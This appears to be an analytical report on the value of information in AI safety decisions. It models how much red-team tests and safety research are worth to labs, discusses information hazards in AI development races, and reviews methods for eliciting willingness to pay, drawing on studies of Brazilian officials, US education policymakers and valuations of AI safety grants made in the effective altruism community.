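A test can provide little evidence about a model even when the model doesn't notice it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result on 520 prompts should change someone's beliefs. If a dangerous model answers 1% of such prompts harmfully and an acceptable one 0.5%, a clean result divides the odds of danger by about 14. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, it reduces the odds by less than a quarter. A 10% chance that the model is dangerous would fall to 0.8% in the first case but only to 7.9% in the second. Rare harms often matter most, and Kaur finds existing public test sets several orders of magnitude too small for them. More skilled testing helps more than extra prompts, but only if it separates dangerous models from acceptable ones, so a technique that gets a harmful answer out of 90% of both kinds is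 no use.

Results also go out of date. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied 2,611 job interviews conducted by an AI agent. The agent's reliability changed even when the company had not deployed a new version. After about five weeks, the uncertainty about its current reliability was as large as the biggest change they saw from any new version, though they call that estimate imprecise. So if a model stays in use for a year, a single test before release is worth less than the formula suggests, unless someone keeps testing the model.

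### Why research is worth more than its first result

So far, the executive can only release or withhold the model, but research can add options. Suppose a project finds a repair that removes any flaw but lowers the payoff by 60. Repairing a model without testing it yields 100 − 60 = 40, which is worse than releasing it unrepaired, so a lab without the test has no use for the discovery. A lab with the test can repair models that raise an alarm, which increases its average payoff from 75 to 75 + 0.175 × 40 = 82, so the research is worth 7 to that lab. It also raises the test's value from 25 to 32.

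A cheaper repair can make the test less valuable. If the repair costs 30, repairing every model without testing is worth 70, and the test adds only 17.25. If the repair were free, the lab would repair every model and the test would be worth nothing. Zhang and Esposito prove a more general result for a company whose agent is already in use. Evaluation has no value if the company can't adjust its repairs to the findings. If it can, greater capacity for repair can make evaluation either more or less valuable. They conclude that a company can't judge its evaluation and repair budgets separately.

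Before the research starts, nobody knows whether it will work. Suppose a project has a 50% chance of finding the repair that costs 60, but needs two years, and the lab plans one release a year for five years. The repair would come in time for three releases, so the project is worth 0.5 × 3 × 7 = 10.5 to the lab. If the project costs 6 a year, the total of 12 is more than it is worth. But if the lab can tell after one year whether the project will succeed, it can stop there half the time, which reduces the expected cost to 9 and makes the project worth starting. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) applies the same approach to a release. In its example, a company considering whether to deploy a robot instead decides whether to keep paying for safety controls and evidence, and leaves the deployment decision for later.

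Timing can matter more than the discount rate. If the project took four years, it would help with only one release and be worth 3.5, a third as much. Discounting at the British Treasury's 3.5% a year would reduce its value by only about 16% over five years. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that when developers race, safety researchers have less time to work with AI systems at any given level of capability before more capable ones replace them.

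How quickly a research result loses value with delay depends on the field. Harding, Belaia and Keith (2022), in *The value of information about solar geoengineering*, studied research into cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. They valued perfect information about how well it works at $9.3 trillion if it arrived in 2020 and about $5 trillion if it arrived in 2120, so a century of delay removed less than half the value. Reducing the uncertainty by a third by 2030 was worth about $4.5 trillion, which suggests that research can be very valuable without settling a question. In the model, a single planner sets climate policy for the whole world, and the starting uncertainty is greater than the evidence supports, which probably inflates the figures. This report has no comparable estimate for AI, where several labs and governments make the decisions and the useful period may be a few years.

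Other labs may benefit as well. If nine competitors have the same test and the same release plans, the project with a 50% chance of success is worth 105 to the ten labs together but still only 10.5 to the one that pays. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, accepts that this leads to too little research, but he also describes an incentive to do too much. Someone who learns next year's weather before anyone else can get rich trading corn. If everybody learns it and nobody can change what they plant, prices adjust and people end up with the corn they would have had anyway. Likewise, an investor would pay well to hear early that a model had failed its safety test, but the public gains only if somebody then fixes or withholds the model.

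### When information does harm

Free information never leaves a single person who maximises expected utility worse off on average. After seeing the result, they can still do what they would have done without it, so choosing afterwards is at least as good as choosing beforehand. The statistician I. J. Good published a proof of this in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

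Skyrms explains what the proof assumes in *The Value of Knowledge*. The test must not change the thing being tested. He illustrates this with a comedy routine in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks that it's dry by lighting it. AI tests can fail this condition too, as the Hugging Face hack showed. The executive must also expect to respond sensibly to the result. An executive who knows that the board will insist on releasing after any clean result, however weak the test, may be right to refuse the test. The proof also needs definite probabilities. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that it doesn't generally hold for people with imprecise beliefs, such as an executive who will say only that the chance of a flaw is between 1% and 20%.

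None of this protects a group of competitors. Suppose two labs can each spend time on the mitigation, which is worth 25 to each of them, or skip it to release sooner. There is a 50% chance that the labs are level, in which case a lab that skips the mitigation while the other uses it takes 40 worth of business from the other. If one lab is far ahead, skipping doesn't change who comes first. While neither lab knows which is true, skipping gains 20 on average but loses 25, so both use the mitigation. Now suppose a published test result shows that they are level. Each lab skips the mitigation to gain 40, or to avoid losing 40, and because both skip it, neither takes any business from the other. Both labs are 25 worse off, and the people exposed to two riskier models are worse off too. If only one lab had known, it would have been 15 better off, as Good's proof implies.

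With 60 at stake instead of 40, the news would help. Both labs would skip the mitigation while they were uncertain, and learning that they were far apart would let them stop skipping it. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* analyses these two effects in a more general model. Armstrong and colleagues had found in a 2016 model that races are more dangerous when everyone's capabilities are public than when each developer knows only its own. The later analysis finds that this holds only in highly decisive races, where a small lead makes victory much more likely. In less decisive races, public knowledge makes everyone better off. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warns that developers who see from published results that they are behind may sacrifice safety to catch up. It suggests reporting only whether a model has crossed a high threshold, which would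 reveal less.

Secrecy can also be dangerous when labs can react to each other over time. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety improves at a fixed rate. A disaster would end both firms' profits. If a firm can hide its progress for longer, it can build a bigger lead before the other responds, which makes an understanding to go slowly harder to keep. Armstrong's developers choose once and never see what the others do next, which may explain much of the difference in results. The repeated version seems more realistic for AI labs, which watch each other's releases closely. In that model, the firms race when the risk of disaster is low and hold back when it is high. Convincing evidence that the risk is smaller than they thought could therefore start a race, while faster progress on safety makes restraint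 easier.

Information can also do harm without any race, by making a risky release acceptable to a lab that doesn't bear all the damage. Suppose the chance of a flaw is 40%, so the lab withholds the model, and suppose the 400 it stands to lose is a tenth of the total damage. A clean test lowers the chance to 10%. The lab then releases, and the opportunity to do so makes the test worth 30 to it. For the public, counting the lab's gains and all the damage, the result is

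$$0.54 \times 100 - 0.06 \times 4{,}000 = -186,$$

compared with 0 if nobody had run the test. A mitigation can do the same by bringing the risk just below the lab's limit but not the public's. A regulator who counted all the damage would allow a release only if the chance of a flaw was below 2.4%, so this model would stay unreleased even after a clean result. To get it under that limit, the test would have to miss no more than about 3% of flawed models, instead of 15%.

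## Methods for eliciting a value

### Asking for a price

The simplest way to learn what a safety test is worth to an executive is to ask. An interviewer might say, "What is the longest you would delay this release to get the results of these tests?" If the executive answers four weeks, and a week of delay costs $10 million, the tests are worth $40 million to the executive. This is called *open-ended* willingness to pay. The question is hard to answer because hardly anyone has a price for a safety test in mind. The executive may rely on whatever number is available, such as the three weeks the safety team asked for. The conversion into dollars can also be wrong, because a fourth week that lets a competitor release first costs much more than the other three.

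With a *price list*, the executive sees delays of one week, two weeks and so on up to eight, and accepts or refuses each in exchange for the results. Someone who accepts three weeks and refuses four values the tests at between $30 million and $40 million. Accepting or refusing a definite offer is easier than inventing a price, and closer to what executives do at work. The main weakness is that the list's range can influence the answer. An executive without a firm opinion might switch near the middle, which is about four weeks on this list but ten on a list that runs to twenty.

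In both formats, nothing happens to an executive who gives a wrong answer. The answers may therefore show hypothetical bias, the gap between what people say they would pay and what they pay when the payment is real.

### The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism

In 1964 Becker, DeGroot and Marschak proposed a procedure in which a false answer costs the respondent something. It works like this:

1. The participant gets a budget, say 100 tokens, and states the most they would pay for an item. This is the bid.
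2. The researcher draws a price at random between 0 and 100.
3. If the price is no higher than the bid, the participant gets the item and pays the price (not the bid).
4. If the price is higher than the bid, the participant keeps all the tokens and doesn't get the item.

Suppose the item is the result of a study, and it is worth 60 tokens to the participant. With a bid of 80 and a price of 70, the participant pays 70 for something worth 60. With a bid of 40 and a price of 50, the participant misses a gain of 10. A bid of 60 avoids both mistakes, because the bid only decides whether the participant buys and has no effect on the price. If all prices are equally likely, the average gain from a bid of *b* is

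$$\frac{1}{100}\int_0^b (60-p)\,dp = \frac{60b - b^2/2}{100}.$$

| Bid | Average gain in tokens |
|---|---|
| 20 | 10 |
| 40 | 16 |
| 50 | 17.5 |
| 60 | 18 |
| 70 | 17.5 |
| 80 | 16 |
| 100 | 10 |

The truthful bid is best, but bidding 50 instead of 60 loses only half a token on average, so people have little reason to think hard about which is right. This matters when they have to work out what something is worth to them, as an executive would with a research project. *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (2025) models respondents who must spend effort to learn their own value, and finds that the average bid can then differ from what informed people would have bid.

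The calculation also assumes that the item has a definite value, whereas buying research is a gamble. Karni and Safra proved that, for gambles, the mechanism reveals a person's true certainty equivalent if and only if the person satisfies the *independence axiom* (reported in Keller, Segal and Wang, 1993, *The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism and generalized utility theories*). The axiom requires that if you prefer A to B, you also prefer a 50% chance of A to a 50% chance of B, when the other 50% brings the same thing in both cases. The mechanism needs this axiom because the random price turns every bid into a larger gamble, in which getting the item is only one possible outcome. Someone might prefer 60 tokens for sure to a risky item purely because the tokens are certain. The random price removes that certainty, so this person may do better with an untruthful bid. The mechanism therefore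 can't be relied on for people who show the certainty effect.

What the mechanism requires is less clear for items that aren't gambles. *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026), a study of what people would pay for AI-generated text, holds that truthful bidding is best even for people who don't maximise expected utility. Another paper makes the opposite claim in its title, *The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism is not necessarily incentive compatible, even for non-random goods*.

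The mechanism also has practical problems. *The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak Mechanism is not Generally Incentive-Compatible in Practice* reports that the top of the price range tends to influence people's stated selling prices, although it gives them no reason to change their answers. Inexperienced bidders also make mistakes, and *Failure of the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak Mechanism in Inexperienced Subjects* (Bull, Courty and colleagues) tests whether this is because they misunderstand the rules. Researchers still use the mechanism as a benchmark for other methods. *A De-biased Direct Question Approach to Measuring Consumers' Willingness to Pay* (2020) compares consumers' answers to direct questions with bids for a university sweatshirt, and cites earlier evidence that such bids don't differ significantly from what people pay in real purchases.

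### What Brazilian officials bid for research

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) provides the closest thing to a market price for research among public decision-makers. In the study, 764 officials from 579 Brazilian municipalities bid for the results of evaluation studies. Almost half were mayors, and the rest were local legislators, municipal secretaries and vice-mayors. An earlier version (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2019) gave the number of officials as 900, apparently because it included 134 who only answered a survey about the studies.

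The researchers recruited the officials during breaks at 14 conferences in 2017 and 2018. Each official worked alone on a tablet for half an hour. Officials first guessed how much an early childhood program, which Brazilian municipalities can run themselves, would improve children's cognitive skills in their own municipality. Then each got 100 lottery tickets for a free trip to the United States and bid some of them, under the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak rules, for the result of one study. The tablet showed only where the study had taken place and how many children took part. Two of the studies were small, from Michigan (123 children) and Jamaica (130), and two were large, from Colombia (1,420) and the United States as a whole (4,667). In a second round, most of the officials got another 100 tickets and bid on each of the other three studies, knowing that only one of the three would go on sale.

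The average bid was 45 tickets. To convert this into money, the researchers had some participants trade tickets for gift cards. These trades implied that a ticket was worth about $0.80, which makes the average bid $36, or less than 1% of a mayor's monthly wage. Bids varied widely, with a standard deviation of 32 tickets, but 99% of the officials bid something. They bid 11% less in the second round than in the first.

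Officials bid 3.8 more tickets (standard error 0.8) for a large study than for a small one, a difference of about 9%. They bid only 0.4 more tickets for studies from Colombia and Jamaica, whose incomes are closer to Brazil's, than for studies from the United States, and that difference could easily be chance. In a follow-up survey that Hjort and colleagues describe in the 2019 version, some officials preferred the studies from poorer countries and a substantial share preferred the American ones, so their preferences may have cancelled out in the average.

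A premium of 9% looks small for a sample at least ten times as large. After seeing a result, officials moved their estimate about 46% of the way towards it if the study was large and 33% if it was small. In the learning model that Hjort and colleagues use, someone who updates correctly and wants to minimise the squared error of their estimate gains accuracy in proportion to this share. Large studies should therefore have been worth about 40% more than small ones. The comparison is rough, partly because the large studies also happened to find smaller effects. But Hjort and colleagues' calculations also suggest that officials responded less to sample size than the model predicts.

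Nearly all the officials had bid, but 28% didn't change their estimate after seeing results. This is also odd, because a result that can't change your mind has no value of information. Rounding explains some of it, since the tablet accepted estimates only in steps of 0.1 standard deviations. Some officials may also have bid out of curiosity, to please the researchers, or to use the results to persuade someone else.

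The bids were real, but officials had little incentive to bid accurately. Hjort and colleagues wanted most officials to see a result, so they set the price at zero in 80–90% of cases, when even an official who bid nothing would get the result. If the price was zero 85% of the time and otherwise equally likely to be anything up to 100 tickets, an official who valued a result at 60 tickets but bid 40 would lose an average of 0.3 tickets, or about 24 cents. The officials were also giving up their own chance of a holiday, so the bids don't measure what they would spend from a municipal budget.

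A second experiment gives better evidence that research affects what officials do. The researchers invited 881 of 1,818 mayors, chosen at random, to a session about studies of reminder letters to taxpayers, and 38% of those invited attended. Attending raised by 10 percentage points the chance that a mayor's municipality was sending such letters 15 to 24 months later. About a third of the municipalities whose mayors were not invited already sent them. The letters are cheap and easy to introduce, unlike most AI safety measures.

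### Calculating a value from gambles

Another approach is to find out how a decision-maker values the possible outcomes, then use value-of-information formulas to calculate what a test is worth. In the release example, releasing a sound model gains $100 million, a flawed one loses $400 million, and the chance of a flaw is 10%.

To get a *certainty equivalent*, the interviewer asks, "Suppose another company offered to buy this model, with all its risks, before release. What is the lowest price you would take?" The executive answers once for an untested model and once for a model that comes with the test. An executive for whom the large loss has a utility of −600, on a scale where each million dollars gained counts as 1, would say $30 million and $72 million. The difference of $42 million is only roughly what the test is worth, because paying for the test would make the bad outcomes slightly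 worse. The main weakness is that each question compares a gamble with a sure sum, so an executive who likes certainty for its own sake will ask too little for the model. The size of this error may also differ between the two gambles.

A *probability equivalent* comes from changing the odds instead of the price: "How high would the chance of a flaw have to be for releasing and withholding to be equally good?" If the executive answers *q*, and withholding has a utility of zero, then

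$$(1-q)\times 100 + q\,u(-400) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad u(-400) = -\frac{1-q}{q}\times 100.$$

An answer of one in seven gives −600. This is a natural question for a regulator, who already has to decide how much risk to allow. But when the answer is a small probability, slight changes in it greatly change the result. An answer of 2% gives −4,900 and 1% gives −9,900, and few people could say with confidence which they meant.

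Both methods assume that the executive treats a stated 10% chance as exactly 10%. Wakker and Deneffe (1996), in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities when Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, proposed the *trade-off method* to avoid this assumption. Suppose the executive is comparing two plans for releasing a model, and the outcome of each depends on whether attackers break its safeguards. The cautious plan earns $20 million if the attackers fail and loses $100 million if they succeed. The bold plan earns $40 million if they fail. The interviewer asks, "How large would the bold plan's loss have to be for the two plans to be equally good?" Say the executive answers $250 million. The interviewer then changes the cautious plan's loss to $250 million and asks again, and this time the executive answers $350 million.

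Write *w* for the weight the executive gives to a successful attack and *w′* for the weight given to a failed one, whatever these may be. The two answers mean that

$$w\,u(-100) + w'u(20) = w\,u(-250) + w'u(40),$$
$$w\,u(-250) + w'u(20) = w\,u(-350) + w'u(40).$$

Rearranging both equations gives

$$u(-100)-u(-250) \;=\; \frac{w'}{w}\,[u(40)-u(20)] \;=\; u(-250)-u(-350).$$

So raising the loss from $100 million to $250 million hurts this executive as much as raising it from $250 million to $350 million. Each additional dollar hurts more as the loss grows. The interviewer has learned this without knowing the chance of an attack or how the executive thinks about that chance.

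Wakker and Deneffe tried the trade-off method on gambles over money and over length of life. People seemed more averse to risk when length of life was at stake, but the method gave utility curves of similar shape for both. The extra caution apparently came from departures from expected utility. An interviewer who relied on certainty equivalents would have mistaken it for a difference in how much the outcomes mattered.

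This robustness requires more questions and more complicated gambles. The interviewer also builds each question from the previous answer, so a careless first answer distorts the ones after it. The method produces only a utility curve, so to value a safety test, the interviewer still needs the executive's probabilities, including how often the test would miss a flaw.

### Choosing between packages

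In a *discrete choice experiment*, respondents repeatedly choose between two packages that differ in several ways. For example, an interviewer could ask, "Which would you commission: a three-week test by your own staff that misses 15% of flawed models, or a five-week test by outsiders that misses 5%?" After many choices, a statistical model estimates how much each feature raises or lowers the chance that people choose a package. Suppose missing ten percentage points fewer flawed models raises that chance by 20 points, and each extra week lowers it by 8. Respondents would then wait up to 20/8 = 2.5 weeks longer for that improvement. If each week of delay costs them $10 million, the improvement is worth $25 million to them.

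Nakajima (2021), in *Evidence-Based Decisions and Education Policymakers*, ran such an experiment with 2,079 people in leadership or administrative jobs at US state and local education agencies. Each person saw five pairs of made-up studies of charter schools and chose the study in each pair that would be more useful for a policy decision in their own district. The studies varied at random in six features, and Nakajima left out their findings so that people couldn't pick the one they agreed with. The estimates below are changes in the probability that a study was chosen.

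| Feature of the study | Compared with | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 students | 500 students | +10.9 |
| 15,000 students | 500 students | +16.4 |
| 10 sites | 1 site | +14.0 |
| 25 sites | 1 site | +14.2 |
| Poverty rate within 5 points of own district | 45 points away | +11.2 |
| Poverty rate 25 points away | 45 points away | +5.2 |
| Share of white students within 5 points | 45 points away | +3.1 |
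| Share of white students 25 points away | 45 points away | +4.0 |
| Same type of area (urban, suburban or rural) | Different type | +7.9 |
| Mix of areas | Different type | +12.6 |
| Experiment based on a lottery | Observational study | +1.4 (not significant) |

The officials preferred larger studies, but the value they placed on extra size fell quickly, and going from 10 sites to 25 added almost nothing. They also wanted studies from places like their own, which the Brazilian officials on average did not. The most worrying result is that they hardly distinguished between experiments, which used charter school admission lotteries, and studies without a lottery, even though federal guidance tells them that experiments are the strongest evidence. A lottery makes the students who get in comparable with those who don't, and without one the two groups may have differed from the start. Officials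 who did better on an 11-question test of scientific reasoning were more likely to choose the experiment, by 1.3 points for each correct answer. If executives read safety tests in the same way, they might pay for thousands of extra prompts and overlook whether the test can distinguish a dangerous model from an acceptable one.

Nakajima's estimates show how features trade off against each other, but they can't be converted into money because none of the six features was a price. *Local knowledge, formal evidence, and policy decisions* (Vivalt, Coville and Kc, 2025), another study of policymakers, expresses values in terms of program results instead of money. In an experiment run with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, policymakers would accept a program with a 5-percentage-point smaller effect on school enrollment if a local expert recommended it. An interviewer could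 similarly ask regulators how much extra risk they would accept in exchange for an outside audit.

The results of these experiments depend on which features the researcher includes, which is a serious weakness. In *What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026), policymakers compared evidence that included the size of a program's effect, its cost and its political context. Effect size and feasibility mattered most, and sample size mattered little. Nakajima's officials may have relied on sample size partly because they had little other information. An experiment about safety tests could mislead in the same way if it left out how competitors would react.

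### Comparing projects in pairs

Choices between two projects show which one a person prefers, but not by how much. *Ratio comparisons* measure this with questions such as "How many times as valuable is a test for deceptive models as a filter for dangerous requests?" If the executive says three times, and would pay $10 million for the filter, the test is worth $30 million to them. One price is enough to put a dollar value on every project in a list. Ten projects need only nine ratios, and the other 36 pairs can be used to check the answers for consistency. The format suits grantmakers, who compare projects all the time, and people in AI safety have tried it on research in their own field.

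Errors multiply, however. If each ratio is too high by a factor of 1.5, a chain of three ratios is too high by a factor of 3.4. A ratio also makes no sense if a project is worth nothing or does harm. The relative value of a test and a mitigation depends on the chance of a flaw, so the interviewer has to specify that chance before asking for the ratio.

### Why executives and regulators are hard to ask

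Even an honest executive may misjudge what they would do if the delay were real. In an interview, nobody has to tell the sales team about the delay or explain a missed target to investors, so the stated value will probably be too high. A study can also be hypothetical even when it is set up like a real purchase. The participants in *Artificial Aesthetics* had $15 to bid with and knew the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak rules, but nobody carried out the purchases, so the paper treats the bids as hypothetical or only weakly motivated.

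Strategic answers are a different problem, because the respondent knows the truth and has a reason to misstate it. An executive who expects lawmakers to read the results may understate the value of testing to avoid a rule that requires it, but might exaggerate that value in front of customers. A regulator might overstate it to get a bigger budget or understate it to avoid a fight with industry. Since the bias can go either way, an interviewer can't remove it by scaling all the answers down.

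Both problems are worse with this group than with the consumers and officials in the experiments. Few people run or regulate AI companies, so each answer has a large influence on the result. In a survey of twelve, an executive who says $90 million instead of $30 million raises the average by $5 million, whereas one false answer hardly matters in a survey of 2,079. Respondents are also easy to identify. Someone who mentions a three-month lead and a cost of $10 million a week has nearly named the company. And they can be held to account for their answers. A low price on preventing deaths could turn up in a lawsuit or at a parliamentary hearing, and if an executive tells an interviewer that the tests are worth six weeks, the safety team may ask for six weeks. Respondents will therefore prefer questions that commit them to nothing, which makes hypothetical bias harder to avoid.

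The obvious remedies conflict. Asking about a fictional company makes it safer to answer honestly but makes the question more hypothetical. Nakajima told participants that their answers might inform priorities at their own agencies, which makes people take a survey seriously but gives them a reason to steer the result. The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism helps with both problems, but only for things a researcher can sell, and a company is unlikely to let a random number decide whether it tests its next model. A researcher could sell executives early access to unpublished test results, much as the Brazilian officials bought theirs, but would learn little from a $36 bid about how executives value a delay that costs $30 million.

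### Asking a dozen people

With a dozen respondents, the discrete choice experiment is the first method to drop. Nakajima's estimate for 2,000 students has a standard error of 1 percentage point. With twelve people answering the same five questions each, the standard error would be about

$$1 \times \sqrt{2079/12} \approx 13 \text{ points},$$

which is larger than the effect itself. Fifty questions each would bring it down to about 4 points at best, and it is hard to imagine an executive sitting through fifty.

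Averages of bids are also imprecise. If twelve officials bid as variably as those in Brazil, an average of 45 tickets would be compatible with a true average of about 25 to 65. This matters less if the twelve are the people who make the decisions, because the interviewer has no larger population to generalise to. The priority is then to measure each person's own value accurately.

That favours methods that produce a value for one person at a time. Price lists and probability equivalents are quick, and ratio comparisons work well for someone with many projects to rank. The trade-off method is worth the extra time when the losses are very large, because a small error in a probability then matters most. An open-ended question at the start of an interview can help find the range a price list should cover, though it may also anchor later answers. Unlike the other decision-makers, grantmakers can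 be asked questions whose answers are carried out. A foundation could ask a grantmaker twenty questions about small grants, pick one at random and act on the answer.

Using two formats with the same person also helps check the answers. Suppose an executive says that releasing and withholding would be equally good if the chance of a flaw were one in seven, and accepts the other figures in the release example. The test is then worth about $40 million to that executive. If the same person accepts a delay of two weeks but refuses three, the price list implies a value of $20–30 million. The interviewer can show the executive both results and ask about the difference. If the results agreed, errors of judgment would seem less likely, but the executive could still be dishonest, since someone who has decided to play down the test can do so in every format.

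## What people in AI safety answer when asked to price research

### Fifteen documents in pairs

In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, Sempere (2022) used ratio comparisons to value research itself. He recruited six researchers from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and funds a lot of AI safety work. They compared 15 documents, ranging from a comment on an internet forum to Claude Shannon's *The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the founding text of information theory. An app showed them two documents at a time, and they estimated how many times as valuable the first was as the second. Each researcher spent one to two hours on this.

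They ranked the documents in fairly similar orders but disagreed enormously about how much more valuable one was than another. For Fin Moorhouse, the most valuable document was worth about 126,000 times as much as the least valuable (5.1 orders of magnitude). For Gavin Leech, it was worth about 4 trillion times as much (12.6 orders of magnitude). The average gap was 7.6 orders of magnitude.

A funder can reject a forum comment without knowing whether it is worth a hundred-thousandth or a trillionth of Shannon's paper. The gaps between neighboring documents in the ranking matter more. If each researcher's values rose by the same factor at every step, that factor would be 2.3 for Moorhouse and 7.9 for Leech. If one document then cost five times as much to produce as the one ranked just below it, Leech should fund the higher-ranked document and Moorhouse the cheaper one, even if they ranked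 all 15 identically.

Some of the disagreement may have come from the question. Sempere reports that some participants didn't know what he meant by "value". It was unclear from the instructions whether to estimate the value of Shannon's theory or the difference his paper made, which would be much smaller if somebody else would have worked out the theory a few years later. Readers of the post also disagreed about plausible ranges. One reached a difference of 11 orders of magnitude by assuming that a short wiki entry had 100,000 times fewer readers than a famous book, covered an issue 1,000 times less important and made 1,000 times fewer new points. Another pointed to an essay arguing that charities within one field probably differ by less than a factor of five.

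Individual researchers also contradicted themselves. Misha Yagudin valued document M at twice L, L at 100 times K, and K at twice J, which makes M worth 2 × 100 × 2 = 400 times as much as J. When he compared M with J directly, he answered 33. The two answers differ by a factor of 12, but an error of only a factor of 2.3 in each of the three steps would produce that gap. For another pair of documents, the ratio was 10 by one route and 50,000 by another.

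The app sorts the documents so that no one can rank A above B, B above C and C above A. The lack of circular rankings is therefore not evidence of coherence, and only the ratios can reveal a contradiction. Leech deliberately tried to be consistent and mostly was, which suggests that some of the incoherence came from haste. But he also had the widest range of values, so his care didn't bring his values closer to the others'.

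### Nine grants valued twice

Later that year, Sempere turned to real funding decisions in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants* (2022). In 2018, Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, had made nine grants of more than $10,000 to reduce risks from AI. They included $1,145,000 for safety research at UC Berkeley and $429,770 for research on the global politics of AI at Oxford. Six participants estimated how much difference each grant had made compared with the others. Four had also taken part in the first exercise, so the two sets of results are not independent.

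The participants used two methods. In the first, they used the same app to compare pairs of grants, but gave a range, such as "2 to 10 times as valuable", instead of one number. In the second, they compared each grant with a reference grant of the same type, then compared the reference grants with a year of work by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. For every grant, each method produced a 90% interval, a range that the participant thought was 90% likely to contain the true value.

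In many cases, the same person's two intervals for the same grant did not overlap. Sempere gives the example of 10 to 100 and 500 to 1,000. The first interval implies about a 5% chance that the value is above 100, while the second implies about a 95% chance that it is above 500, so no single set of probabilities can produce both. Sempere thinks the intervals were generally too narrow, perhaps because some participants estimated a grant's average value instead of the range its actual value might fall in. Narrower intervals are less likely to overlap, so a clearer question might have reduced the number of contradictions.

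After seeing both results, each participant gave a best guess. One assigned 71% of the total value to the Oxford grant, which received at most 11% of the money. By that estimate, the Oxford grant did at least 20 times as much good per dollar as the other eight combined. A funder who believed this would want to find more grants like it, although a second $430,000 for the same researchers might have achieved much less than the first.

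About a month later, most of the participants discussed the grants for an hour. They then divided roughly 100 units of value among the nine grants, and this time their estimates mostly agreed. For one grant, all six ranges included the values from 48 to 54. The narrowest range ran from 48 to 90. But the widest ran from 0.1 to 1,000, so it would have overlapped with almost any other range, and its upper end was about ten times the total they were dividing.

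Sempere considers the convergence a weak sign of accuracy. People's estimates should move closer together when they share what they know, and it makes sense for a group to defer to whoever knows a grant best, but social pressure could produce the same convergence. A reader of the first exercise suggested that people discussing a project may also give more weight to each other's criticisms than to each other's praise, which could lead a group to agree on values that are too low. Sempere suggests having a separate group estimate the same grants without hearing the discussion, to help distinguish these explanations.

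The convergence was between different people's answers, so it also doesn't show that anyone became more coherent. Before the discussion, individuals contradicted themselves when they valued the grants by two methods. Nobody repeated that comparison afterwards, so their answers might have conflicted as much as before. Even the change in agreement between people is hard to measure, because Sempere collected averages before the discussion and medians after it.

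An anonymous procedure would reduce the social pressure. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used one with 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the experts rated risks anonymously in three rounds and saw each other's reasons between rounds. When they named their top three concerns, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8%. The experts were judging risks rather than grants, so this doesn't prove that anonymity preserved the disagreement, but it shows that experts can share their reasons without reaching consensus.

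Sempere recommends a slower method for important decisions, which is to estimate each step between a grant and its effect. His example is GovAI, the Oxford group behind the 2018 grant. He assumes a 12% chance that someone builds artificial general intelligence before 2030, a 30% chance that this happens in Britain, and a 90% chance that the developer is then DeepMind. He also assumes that GovAI's work raises the chance of a good outcome in that case from 50% to 55%. The reduction in existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) is then

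$$0.12 \times 0.30 \times 0.90 \times 0.05 \approx 0.16\%.$$

Sempere reports 0.081%, half as much, apparently because he also multiplied by the original 50%. When he replaced the single numbers with ranges, he got 0.52%. These estimates are no more stable than the ratio comparisons, but a reader can find and correct the mistake. Nobody can tell from Yagudin's 33 and 400 which answer is further from the truth.

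### The price of an extra researcher

None of these ratios is a price, because the participants never compared research with money. The blogger Scott Alexander included money in a survey he reported in *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* (2024). He invited readers with experience in AI alignment, especially in grantmaking, to value different goods relative to one extra technical alignment researcher graduating from a training program like MATS. He got 61 responses and excluded 11, most of them because the respondent had failed a comprehension question.

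One of the goods was $1 million for a smart grantmaker who shared the respondent's values. The median respondent valued this as much as eight researchers, which implies $125,000 per researcher. This is closer to a willingness to pay than anything in Sempere's exercises, but it is hypothetical and the money belongs to someone else. Alexander warns that answers varied widely, and he rounds the figure to $100,000 for his other calculations.

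A reader with knowledge of MATS's costs commented that $100,000 was about four to five times the cost of adding one trainee, which puts that cost at $20,000–25,000. Taken alone, this suggests MATS should have expanded. Another reader objected that respondents had valued a typical graduate, whereas extra money would pay for the weakest applicant admitted. Many trainees have also spent hundreds of hours on the subject beforehand, and someone has to pay for the institutions that helped them. The first reader replied that mentors choose trainees by very different criteria, so no single ranking identifies the weakest, and that a bigger program can take on mentors it would otherwise turn away. If an additional trainee were worth 80% as much as a typical one, the value would still be more than three times the cost of training. The other costs could close that gap if they were large, but the respondents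 didn't estimate them.

The answers about policy drew stronger objections. Respondents had valued a five-percentage-point improvement in US AI policy about as highly as $8.1 million for a good grantmaker, or 13 technical academics. One reader found so low a value extremely implausible, because the US government can make binding rules for all the leading labs, and concluded that respondents greatly overrated their own community. Someone replied that influential think tanks were asking for grants of $2–5 million, so $8 million might buy that much improvement. Others thought "five percentage points" was too vague to value. One of them said that if US competence on AI risk was close to zero, 5% of it was easy to achieve.

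Readers also calculated new exchange rates from the survey's medians. They worked out, for example, that US policy mattered 3.25 times as much as the internal policies of one big company. Medians can mislead when someone combines them like this. Suppose three coherent people compare projects A, B and C:

| | A compared with B | B compared with C | A compared with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 1 | 10 | 10 |
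| Second person | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Third person | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Median | 2 | 2 | 10 |

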